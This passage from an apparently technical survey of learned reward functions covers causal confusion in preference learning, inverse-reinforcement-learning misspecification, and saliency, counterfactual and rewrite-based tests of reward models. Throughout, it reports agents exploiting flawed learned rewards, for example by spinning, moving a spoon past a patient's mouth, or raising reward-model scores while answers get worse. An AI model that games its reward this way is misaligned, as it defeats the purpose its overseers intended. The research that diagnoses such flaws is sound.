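In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They produced trajectories of varying quality by replacing some of an expert's actions with random ones, then used the true reward to label which trajectory was better in each of 52,326 pairs. They trained a reward network on these labels and an agent on the network's rewards.

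| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agent that failed at the reaching task scored 45 on the learned reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored only 3 on it, so poor training doesn't explain these failures.

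The reaching agent folded its arm and spun because the network had given speed a small positive weight. It learned this weight because faster movement went with slightly higher reward in the training data. Even a small weight can add a lot of reward if the agent can make the feature very large. For example, a weight of 0.1 adds at most 0.3 while speeds stay below 3, but it adds 10 at a speed of 100.

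In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance, which becomes negative and keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs improved the reaching agent almost in proportion to the number removed, but it didn't help with feeding, where the network misused a relevant input, the spoon's position.

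Leaving out relevant inputs can be just as harmful. In one comparison, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4% when the reward network couldn't observe the food, because it could not penalise spills. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. A reward network may therefore need information that the agent doesn't need to act well.

More data helped in some tasks. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but success at scratching stayed near zero. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task whose true reward depends mostly on forward speed, the learned reward was wrong with 780 comparisons and roughly right with 7,140. The learned reward seems much less likely to go wrong when the objective is simple and has an obvious matching input. Scratching, by contrast, requires contact, movement between contacts and limited force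 all at once. Tien and colleagues greatly improved performance on it by giving the network an input that directly indicated a successful scratch.

### Asking for reasons

The work of Hwang and colleagues adds a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a trainable network to turn a trajectory into a vector φ, and a fixed language model to turn the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the dot product φ·θ. Splitting φ into a part along ψ and a part at right angles to it splits the reward in two:

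r = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / |ψ|² + remainder

Training makes the first term predict the preference by itself. The stricter version also pushes the remainder to be equal for the two trajectories, so that nothing unrelated to the reason can explain the choice. The looser version only pushes the first term to differ more between the trajectories than the remainder does, which suits data where people have many different reasons.

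In one test of the method, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. With the colours swapped, the strict version of the method predicted 82% of preferences correctly for picking and 94% for placing, compared with 60% and 82% for a model trained on both tasks without reasons.

The gain was larger when the model worked from camera images. When the training tasks were picking and pushing, accuracy on picking after the swap rose from 17%, far worse than guessing, to 71%. Reasons also helped when only a quarter of the comparisons included them, with accuracy on picking still reaching 78% in the experiment without images.

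Part of the improvement comes from the choice of tasks. The vector for "the cube is larger" is fixed, but the network that produces φ can still represent colour along it. If the larger cube were red in every task, a network that did this would fit the data perfectly. In fact, the tasks share a reason but pair it with opposite colours, so no single colour can explain the choices. This variety also helps a model without reasons. With four tasks and no images, that model averaged 86% after the swap and ReCouPLe averaged 88%, but with images the figures were 70.5% and 98.5%.

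A program generated all the preferences and reasons in these experiments. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. People may also give a plausible reason that didn't determine their choice, and the method would then tie the reward to the wrong feature.

### Separating causes from correlates

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove spurious features from language-model rewards without asking for reasons. Their model, CausalRM, converts the network's representation of a prompt and response into two vectors. One should contain the causes of people's preferences, and the other everything else, such as length. Four pressures shape them:

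- The reward depends only on the causal vector, which training fits to the preferences.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal vector contains.
- A second network tries to predict preferences from the other vector, and training changes the representation to make it fail.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both vectors, so information cannot simply disappear.

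To test CausalRM, the researchers added a spurious feature, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. This lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7. On familiar maths benchmarks, language models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard reward model and 72.5% for those trained with the best alternative.

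The results are better than the design alone suggests. None of the four pressures identifies which features are causes. A planted phrase that predicts preferences is useful in the causal vector, and it must be removed from the other vector for the second network to fail. Only the information penalty works against keeping the phrase in the causal vector. InfoRM, an earlier reward model that relies on such a penalty, lost 4.0 points in the same test, so the full design does add something beyond the penalty. But if a feature accompanied good answers throughout the data, there would be no evidence in the data that it wasn't a cause.

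### When the learner misunderstands the person

Even a learner that has all the relevant features must assume something about how people's choices follow from what they want. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, gives simple examples of how this can go wrong. If a person takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut, the learner infers that something along the way is rewarding. If they turn down a gamble with a better average outcome because they dislike risk, the learner infers that they value the safe option more. A learner makes the same kind of mistake if it assumes that people judge clips by total reward when they actually judge them by regret.

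It would be natural to learn people's biases from their behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer knows the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover both p and R. Suppose the policy is always to walk to a goal. At least four explanations fit:

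- The person plans well and wants to reach the goal.
- The person always picks the worst plan for their aims and wants to avoid the goal.
- The person walks to the goal whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero.
- The person considers only the next action, and the reward is 1 for whichever action they in fact take.

A helpful assistant would bring the person to the goal if the first explanation were true and keep them away from it if the second were true. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the observer in this argument already knows what the person would do in every situation. Earlier sections described ambiguities that disappear when an observer sees the same optimal agent in enough environments, but this ambiguity remains.

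### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When explanations fit equally well, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has two steps and uses c for the length of a few extra lines of code.

1. Any pair that fits can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.
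2. A short program can turn the policy into the third or fourth explanation above, so the length of each is at most K(π) + c.

Together these inequalities put the third and fourth explanations within 2c of the shortest possible one. A similar argument covers the second explanation. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The program needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

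Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider correct is longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct planner would have to contain the size of this bias for each good. The problem of the opposite reward doesn't depend on this conjecture. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair has a very short code.

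The main reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann make themselves, is that a few assumptions about people, taken from outside the data, may be enough. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

Even a weak assumption, that people get what they want more often than an agent acting at random, is enough to rule out the opposite reward. It doesn't rule out a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, because that reward makes every habit and slip optimal. Excluding that reward requires an assumption about rewards, such as that they depend on outcomes and not on actions. These assumptions are plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann hope, and do not prove, that a small set will suffice.

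Evidence about how a person decides could also help identify their reward. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above a half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls because it is below a half, she wants to lose. She calls in both cases, so an observer of this one hand can distinguish the two rewards only from her reasoning, and only if they know what each step of it represents.

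### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

In practice a learner has to assume some model of the person, and that model may be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how much error the learner can tolerate in the standard models, assuming unlimited data. One is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Q* is the action's optimal expected return, as before, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions.

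| Model the learner assumes | Errors that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't determine the ranking |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

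A wrong β in the Boltzmann model is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the person's β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learned reward is twice as large as the true one. Someone who picks the best action 90% of the time, however much is at stake, doesn't fit the Boltzmann model, but the learner still gets the optimal policies right, though it may misjudge how bad the other actions are. The learner can get the optimal policies wrong when people make a mistake more often than not, such as taking the long route because they have never heard of the shortcut.

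A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment breaks the guarantee for all three. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even slightly wrong values are not guaranteed to give similar policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. Even if the assumed discount factor is only slightly wrong, some learned reward fits the behaviour perfectly but lies at least 0.5 from the true reward on a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two rewards are close to unrelated.

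Potential shaping cancels out at only one discount factor. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.90. Adding 0.90Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the learned reward doesn't change how well it fits, but for an agent that discounts at 0.91 it leaves an extra −0.01Φ(s'). If Φ is −1,000 in some state, the agent receives an extra 10 each time it enters that state, which can outweigh everything the person cared about. Errors about the environment have a similar effect. If a learner assumes that a robot never slips, but it slips 1% of the time, an arbitrary reward of 1,000 for slipping adds 10 on average.

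These are worst cases. A learner that penalises large rewards would be very unlikely to choose a potential of −1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid the problem, as long as the candidates still include the true reward. For example, if only one move has a non-zero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The preference for sparse rewards can therefore protect against a wrong discount factor when the true reward is sparse.

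Small errors in the observed behaviour can also distort the learned reward. A person who values one of two options 0.01 more than the other, and who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, chooses the preferred option 50.25% of the time. Someone with the opposite preference chooses that same option 49.75% of the time. Even after 10,000 choices, the standard error is half a percentage point, as large as the gap between the two people's rates. Skalse and Abate proved that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, some pairs of very different rewards produce almost the same behaviour.

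How serious such errors look depends on how they are measured. Hong and colleagues studied the same sensitivity in 2022, using the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny even when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. For example, one reward might give 0.01 at a goal and the other −0.01. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide.

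### Low error and high regret

A learned reward can lead to bad behaviour even when the model of people is correct and the fit is very accurate. Suppose an agent can choose among many plans, and the best has a true value of 1. The learned reward is correct for every plan except a useless one, to which it assigns a value of 2 instead of 0. If one in a thousand test trajectories follows the useless plan, the average error is 0.002. Only about 0.2% of randomly drawn comparisons involve that plan, so the reward predicts at least 99.8% of error-free preferences correctly. Yet an agent that maximises the learned reward always picks the useless plan, so its regret, the difference in true value between the best plan and the one it picks, is 1.

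The test error is an average over the trajectories in the data, whereas the agent looks for the highest reward among all possible trajectories. If the useless plan were ten times rarer in the data, the error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would still be 1. A test set may not even contain the plan. Tien and colleagues built their 1,770 test comparisons from 60 trajectories, and a plan that occurs once in a thousand trajectories would be absent from a sample of that size 94% of the time.

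Limiting how far the agent departs from the data restores a guarantee on its performance. If it may follow each plan at most ten times as often as the data do, it follows the useless one at most 1% of the time. In general, if the limit is k and the average error is ε, the agent loses at most 2kε compared with the best policy under the same limit. Here that bound is 0.04. The KL penalty in language-model training is a looser version of this limit, because it restricts the average departure, not the departure for each response. Such penalties can fail. When Tien and colleagues added one estimated by a classifier, their agent learned to exploit the classifier too, so its performance got worse.

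Their measurements also show that a learned reward's accuracy on the training data can differ from its accuracy on the states an agent goes on to visit. In one comparison, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data, with EPIC distances of 0.21 and 0.23 respectively. On the states that agents visited while optimising the learned reward, the larger network was further from the true reward, with distances of 0.71 and 0.60.

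Tien and colleagues worked with small networks, but Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch in language models with 7 billion parameters. On five unfamiliar maths benchmarks, the reward model InfoRM picked the better answer 82.5% of the time and another, GoalRM, did so 82.2% of the time. The language model trained on GoalRM then solved 88.5% of the problems, but the one trained on InfoRM solved 49.9%, down from 80.0% before this training. During that training, the scores InfoRM gave kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

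### Training a new agent on a finished reward

Collecting comparisons while the agent trains, as Christiano and colleagues did, should expose the useless plan soon after the agent tries it. Researchers then usually judge the reward by how well that agent performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the finished reward would work for other agents. They froze the reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and measured that agent's performance on the true reward.

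In HalfCheetah, the original agent trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total, with 2,000 simulated comparisons in each case. More training made the original agent better and the new agents worse, probably because it changed which clips were compared. The procedure had 50 rounds, so the original agent trained for 160,000 steps between rounds with the largest budget and 20,000 with the smallest. With the largest budget, it soon produced mostly good clips, so few comparisons covered the progression from bad behaviour to good. A new agent starts with bad behaviour, where the reward was learned from little data.

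A gridworld experiment shows the fault more directly. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half, where the agent should stay, and an outside half. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so few comparisons included outside states, and the reward network sometimes gave those states very high rewards by accident. Some new agents sought out those states and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks fixed this, because the networks rarely gave accidentally high rewards to the same states, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the problem.

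The severity depends on the environment. In a smaller grid with a single goal, more training increased the reward's EPIC distance from the true one but didn't harm new agents. McKinney and colleagues used simulated preferences and simple true rewards, and caution that averaging networks may not be enough in larger systems.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later repeated the test on flawed rewards that had been repaired using feedback. New agents trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when an agent trained for many more steps than the repair process had used. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible advice, but a reward that needs such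 a limit still contains errors that longer training can expose.

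## Testing a reward with saliency maps and counterfactual inputs

An analyst can also test a reward function without training an agent on it, by changing the function's input and recording how the output changes. Michaud and colleagues did this in three ways.

### Heat maps and hand-made inputs

*Gradient saliency* computes the derivative of the reward with respect to each input, such as the brightness of each pixel. A large derivative means slightly changing that pixel would noticeably change the reward. Plotting the sizes of the derivatives over the image gives a *saliency map*. Derivatives can mislead because they describe only slight changes. Suppose a network computes the reward as 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))), where x is 1 if an object is present and 0 if it is absent. With the object present, the derivative is only 0.07, but removing the object lowers the reward from 0.99 to 0.01.

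An *occlusion map* uses larger changes. The analyst blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is or, if the input contains several frames, how it is moving. This suits video games, where an object covers many pixels and no single pixel matters much. But blurring an empty area leaves it empty, so if the reward is high because the goal is missing from the image, the map can't show that.

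*Counterfactual inputs* are inputs that the analyst builds by hand, including some that might never occur in the environment. They take more work than a saliency map, but they can test a specific claim about the reward. A map shows which parts of the input matter, not how the reward uses them. For example, the rules "1 when the agent covers the goal" and "1 when no goal is visible" both depend on the goal's pixels, so either could produce a bright spot there. An image with no goal distinguishes them, because only the second rule gives it a reward of 1.

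Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reached a similar view of saliency maps for agents that play Atari games. They reviewed how researchers used the maps and found that the explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. After testing three types of map with counterfactuals, they recommended treating the maps as a tool for exploration rather than explanation.

### How counterfactuals exposed the gridworld reward

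Michaud and colleagues used both kinds of evidence to discover that their gridworld reward was high whenever no goal was visible. The goal block appeared at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the network received an image from before each move and one from after it. The correct rule needs both images, because only the earlier one shows a goal that the agent then covers. But the saliency map was bright almost entirely in the later image. The researchers therefore guessed that the network gave 0 if the later image contained a visible goal and 1 otherwise. They tested this guess with three hand-made moves:

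| Hand-made move | Correct reward | Prediction of the guess | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | 1 | About 1 |
| Agent covers one of two goal blocks | 1 | 0 | About 0 |
| Agent reaches a goal, with many others in view | 1 | 0 | A large negative number |

The first two results fit the guess and contradict the correct rule. The third contradicts both, since the output keeps falling as more goal blocks appear instead of stopping at 0. The saliency map led the researchers to the right part of the input, but they needed counterfactuals to find out how the network used it.

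The researchers then built a version of the gridworld that always had a goal in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, instead of the correct 1 and 0. Agents trained on it still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal earned more than not reaching one.

### The ball and the score display

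Michaud and colleagues also studied two Atari games, with a true reward of 1 for scoring a point and 0 otherwise. Their networks took the four latest frames as input and learned from correct labels. In Breakout, the occlusion maps mostly highlighted the ball, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball hits a brick. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the maps highlighted the score display.

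The difference comes from when each game updates its display. Seaquest shows the new score at the same time step as the reward, so a network can detect a point from a change in the score's pixels, without recognizing the digits. Breakout updates its display one step after the reward, which is too late to help.

To check this, the researchers removed the score from both games without retraining the reward networks. The Breakout reward still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest reward became much noisier. They then trained agents for 10 million steps in each version and measured their returns on the game's own reward:

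| Game | Agent trained on the game's reward | Agent trained on the learned reward | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout with score | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout without score | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest with score | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest without score | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The maps would not have predicted these returns. The Breakout reward depended on the right object and its outputs looked correct, but agents trained on it earned well under half as much as agents trained on the game's own reward. Without the score, its main source of information, the Seaquest reward produced an agent that came closer to the comparison agent. The researchers give no spread across training runs, so the rise from 41% to 58% may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that removing the score made the reward useless.

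### Large changes that don't matter

Michaud and colleagues conclude more generally from these experiments that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important, while an agent's behaviour depends on how rewards compare with one another. If an agent can choose between three end states with rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0, multiplying all the rewards by 100 changes the first by 99 without affecting the agent's choice. Swapping the first two rewards changes each by only 0.01 but sends the agent to a different state.

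Potential shaping causes the same problem. On the four-state chain, the reward shaped by distance depends on the agent's position at every step, so a saliency map would highlight position at every step. The original reward ranks all policies in the same order but depends on position only at the goal. Simplifying the reward before making the map could remove some of these harmless dependencies. Michaud and colleagues suggest building new methods around a measure such as EPIC, which ignores shaping and scale. They also warn against the opposite mistake of trusting a reward because no fault appeared in the maps.

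### Counterfactual trajectories

A hand-made image can show a situation that no sequence of actions leads to, and a single image can't show a plan. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) therefore compares pairs of partial trajectories, which are short stretches of behaviour. The two trajectories in a pair start in the same state but involve different actions, and the user sees the average reward for each. For example, if a car that drives straight gets +4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets +2, a user might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

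A program searches for the alternatives, starting from a full trajectory by an agent trained on the learned reward. It tries every state in the trajectory as a branching point and builds an alternative from each, one action at a time. Before choosing an action, it simulates ten random continuations, scores the resulting explanations and takes the action with the best estimated score. It skips actions that the agent would take with a probability of 0.3% or less. It can also choose to stop, in which case it cuts the original stretch to the same length. The best-scoring pair across all branching points becomes the explanation.

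The score is a weighted sum of six criteria, which Wehner and colleagues adapted from research on explanation and from psychology:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards, in either direction |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings in the two trajectories |
| Diversity | A length, starting time and direction of change unlike those of earlier explanations |
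| State importance | A starting state where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others |
| Realisticness | A higher reward for the alternative than for the original |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

Realisticness is defined as a difference in rewards, on the reasoning that an agent trained on the reward would be more likely to produce a trajectory that scores well on it. The criterion makes the search favour cases where the agent could have done better, while validity is equally satisfied by cases where it could have done worse.

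Wehner and colleagues measured how informative the explanations were by using a neural network as a stand-in for a person. They applied adversarial IRL to demonstrations in a gridworld where the player rescues seven people from a burning building, then generated explanations of the learned reward. They gave the network 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object, and trained it on 800 explanations to predict each trajectory's average reward and the difference between the two trajectories in each pair. They then compared its predictions with the learned reward on 600 unseen explanations.

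Explanations from the search worked best. A simpler method, which deviates from the original for three steps and then follows the agent's policy, did somewhat worse, and random alternatives did much worse. But no correlation exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including too few examples, information lost in the 46 features, and noise in the reward, which often differed between situations that looked alike.

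Of the six criteria, validity had the strongest link to how much the stand-in learned, while sparsity had little link, or even a negative one. A person might need sparsity much more, since people can compare only a few features at once. The search produced trajectories that averaged just 2.8 steps, so the explanations showed little of the longer plans that motivated using trajectories.

Shaping can also distort short comparisons. Two stretches that start in the same state but end in different ones can have different rewards merely because the end states have different potentials. On the chain, one shaped version of the all-zero reward gives 1.2 for stepping forward from s0 and 0.3 for waiting there, so anyone relying on a one-step counterfactual would wrongly conclude that the reward favours progress.

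### Letting a person reject the explanation

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses explanations to correct the reward as well as to check it. In its main example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for pedestrians walking dogs, but no dog ever appears alone. Several rewards fit these recordings, including one for stopping only when a pedestrian and a dog appear together, one for stopping for either, and one for stopping for any object, even a plastic bag. The second is intended, but the car may learn the first and fail to stop for a stray dog.

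A tester chooses a state from the recordings and sees its learned reward, along with a number for each feature's influence on that reward. This number can be the derivative of the reward with respect to the feature. For example, if the feature "dog" has a low number, the tester can reject the explanation, even though no recording shows a dog alone. The program then offers an explanation from another reward that fits the recordings, and the tester picks the better explanation. For linear rewards, the program rules out every candidate reward whose explanations conflict with the tester's choices, then repeats the test with the most probable reward that remains.

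The mathematics is simplest for a linear reward, wᵀφ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their weights. Its derivative with respect to the features is w in every state, so a tester who could give the correct derivatives for one state would determine the whole reward. Choosing between two explanations provides less information. If the explanations differ in random directions, each choice eliminates half of the remaining candidate rewards on average, so seven choices eliminate about 99%. Mahmud and colleagues note that real explanations may not differ randomly.

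Many saliency maps show the size of a derivative but not its sign. With five features, up to 2⁵, or 32, rewards can therefore match a perfect explanation. This ambiguity reduced performance in a simulated version of the dog example, where the best possible average reward was −2.00. A method that learned only from ranked trajectories scored −4.19. Adding a tester's choices between signed derivatives improved the score to −2.01, but adding choices between unsigned ones lowered it to −15.6. The unsigned maps showed that "dog" was important but not whether the reward for stopping should be positive or negative. In another task, where it was unclear whether a penalty applied to water or to a location on the grid, both signed and unsigned derivatives led to optimal behaviour.

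Extra trajectories could not replace this feedback. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories in the linear tasks and 1,024 in the non-linear ones because the additional data came from the same situations. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the tester's feedback is accurate and that the features have meanings the tester can judge. A neural network's derivatives also vary between states, so approving its explanations in some states provides weaker assurance about others. In a non-linear route-planning task, the corrected reward led to an average of −4.41, better than the −6.20 without explanations but short of the optimal −3.58.

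### What people learn from reward explanations

Few studies have measured whether people understand a reward better after seeing an explanation. Sanneman and Shah argued in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people could teach an agent faster if they saw the gaps in its understanding of the reward. They then compared a broad range of explanations in scenarios of varying complexity in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Grouping related features by hand into broader ones gave a good balance between understanding and mental effort.

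Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to create such groups automatically. Their method chooses the groups Z that maximise

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where X is the features, Y is the reward, and I measures shared information in bits. The first term favours groups that predict the reward well, and the second penalises detail. Suppose four equally common squares have rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Naming the exact square takes two bits, while naming "high" or "low" takes one and predicts each reward to within 0.05.

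In experiments with a navigation task and a colour-based collecting task, participants reported a higher workload with more complex explanations. The error in the rewards predicted by a grouping was related to how well participants understood the features' roles. It was related to their understanding of the resulting policy only in the navigation task, perhaps because the pictures in the collecting task were harder to read. The grouping also shares a weakness with saliency maps, because it weights errors in reward by their size. In the example above, the label "high" hides which of the two best squares the agent would choose.

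Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested whether explanations help people correct a reward. A robot arm had to carry a mug upright and close to the table while avoiding a laptop and people. The initial demonstrations it received neglected one of these aims. Twelve participants gave it new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its current reward, and after reading a sentence that named the feature the robot was uncertain about. The sentence always named the right feature.

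The learned reward improved only after the explanation, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. Much of this difference came from how the researchers combined the demonstrations. After an explanation, they relied on the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature and on the old ones for the other features. Without this weighting, the reward also got worse after an explanation, by 0.017. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. But the weighting makes sense only if people knew which feature to concentrate on, which they learned from the explanation.

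People who had watched the robot often misidentified the neglected feature, so watching an agent may not be enough to diagnose its reward. However, explanations didn't significantly reduce workload, and participants didn't clearly prefer them. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

### Rewriting a response

For text, which has no obvious equivalent to blurring part of an image, an analyst can rewrite a response and compare the reward model's scores before and after. This tests the model from outside, whereas some other methods trace the score through the network. To find out whether the model favours friendly wording, for example, the analyst has a language model add or remove friendly phrases. The rewritten response is a counterfactual input, but the language model may change other things too.

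*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this. In one, a rewrite was meant to make a response to "Why can cattle fly?" answer directly before giving any context. The original response was muddled and mentioned cattle having wings. The rewrite put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, which raised the score from 0.30 to 3.03. But this also made the response clearer about the facts, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the increase came from directness.

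Another pair of rewrites tested whether the model rewards asking the user what type of wave they mean. Adding this question to one response raised its score by 2.47, while removing it from another lowered the score by only 0.31. The added question also replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, which may explain much of the larger change.

An earlier method, RATE (2024), corrects for such side effects by rewriting twice. Suppose friendliness adds 1 to a score, and rewriting adds 0.5 because the language model also polishes the prose. A friendly response scores 3. The unfriendly rewrite scores 2.5, so friendliness appears to be worth 0.5. If a second rewrite restores the friendliness without adding more polish, the result scores 3.5. Comparing the two rewrites then gives the correct value of 1. The correction works only as far as both rewrites have the same side effects. It wouldn't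 help if making a response friendlier always made it longer.

### Testing explanations in both directions

RewardExplainer is a language model trained to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. It might write that the better response "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". He et al. test each explanation by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

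The explainer first learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. It then produced several candidate explanations for each pair of responses, and direct preference optimisation trained it to prefer those that passed in both directions. In the final test, each method gave three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. The ranges below cover three reward models and, for RewardExplainer, three versions built on different language models.

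| Method | Passed when adding | Passed when removing | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardExplainer | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |
| GPT-4o | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| Contrastive Explanations, which uses a fixed list of attributes | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |

So more than half of RewardExplainer's explanations still failed in at least one direction. For a rough comparison, a quarter would pass both tests if each rewrite moved the score up or down at random. A failure could mean that the explanation was wrong or that the rewrite was poor. A pass doesn't show much either, because even a small change in the right direction counts, and a side effect of the rewrite could have caused it.

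He and colleagues tried to limit side effects by finding the words that express a behaviour and then editing only around them where possible. In a separate check of 50 response pairs, two language models, one of which had written the rewrites, gave them average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing the intended behaviour and little else. The muddled cattle answer and the moon question come from this check, so a high average doesn't rule out important side effects. Training the explainer on the results of rewriting could also teach it to name behaviours that a language model tends to add in ways that raise the score, even if the behaviours themselves don't cause the increase.

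Using the explanations to repair a reward model provides a more independent test. From 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences, including preferences for padding and more polished wording. They added these features to responses that people had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep ranking those responses below the preferred ones. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to only 76.2%, so targeting the six preferences added about 2.5 percentage points.

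## Rewards whose parameters can be read directly

Analysts probe reward networks from outside because nobody can understand millions of weights by reading them. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing a reward that people can read, such as a weighted sum of named features, a small decision tree or a short program. Reading such a reward shows exactly how it is calculated. The reward may still fail to match the preferences it was meant to capture, and someone who has read every line may still not foresee what an agent will do to maximise it.

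### What a weight means

Suppose a driver's reward for a trip is −0.2 per minute and −1 per hard brake. A 20-minute trip with three hard brakes earns −4 − 3 = −7, while a 24-minute trip with one earns −4.8 − 1 = −5.8, so the driver prefers the slower trip.

Doubling both weights would leave every such preference the same, so their ratio matters more than either weight alone. Since 1/0.2 = 5, the driver would accept up to five extra minutes to avoid one hard brake. This exchange rate depends on the units. If the data record time in seconds, the weight on time becomes −0.0033, and a careless reader might conclude that the driver hardly cares about time, even though the reward hasn't changed.

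Analysts sometimes correct for units by multiplying each weight by how much its feature typically varies. If trips typically differ by about ten minutes and half a hard brake, time shifts the reward by 2 and braking by 0.5, so time determines more of the driver's choices. But this result depends on the roads as well as the driver. In a city with more emergency stops, braking would determine more choices even if the driver traded time against braking at the same rate.

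A weighted sum also trades any two features at a single fixed rate. The tenth hard brake lowers the reward by the same five minutes' worth as the first, and a minute lowers it by the same amount whether or not the driver is late. To represent a driver who hates being late, the designer has to add a feature such as "minutes after the appointment".

### When two features share the credit

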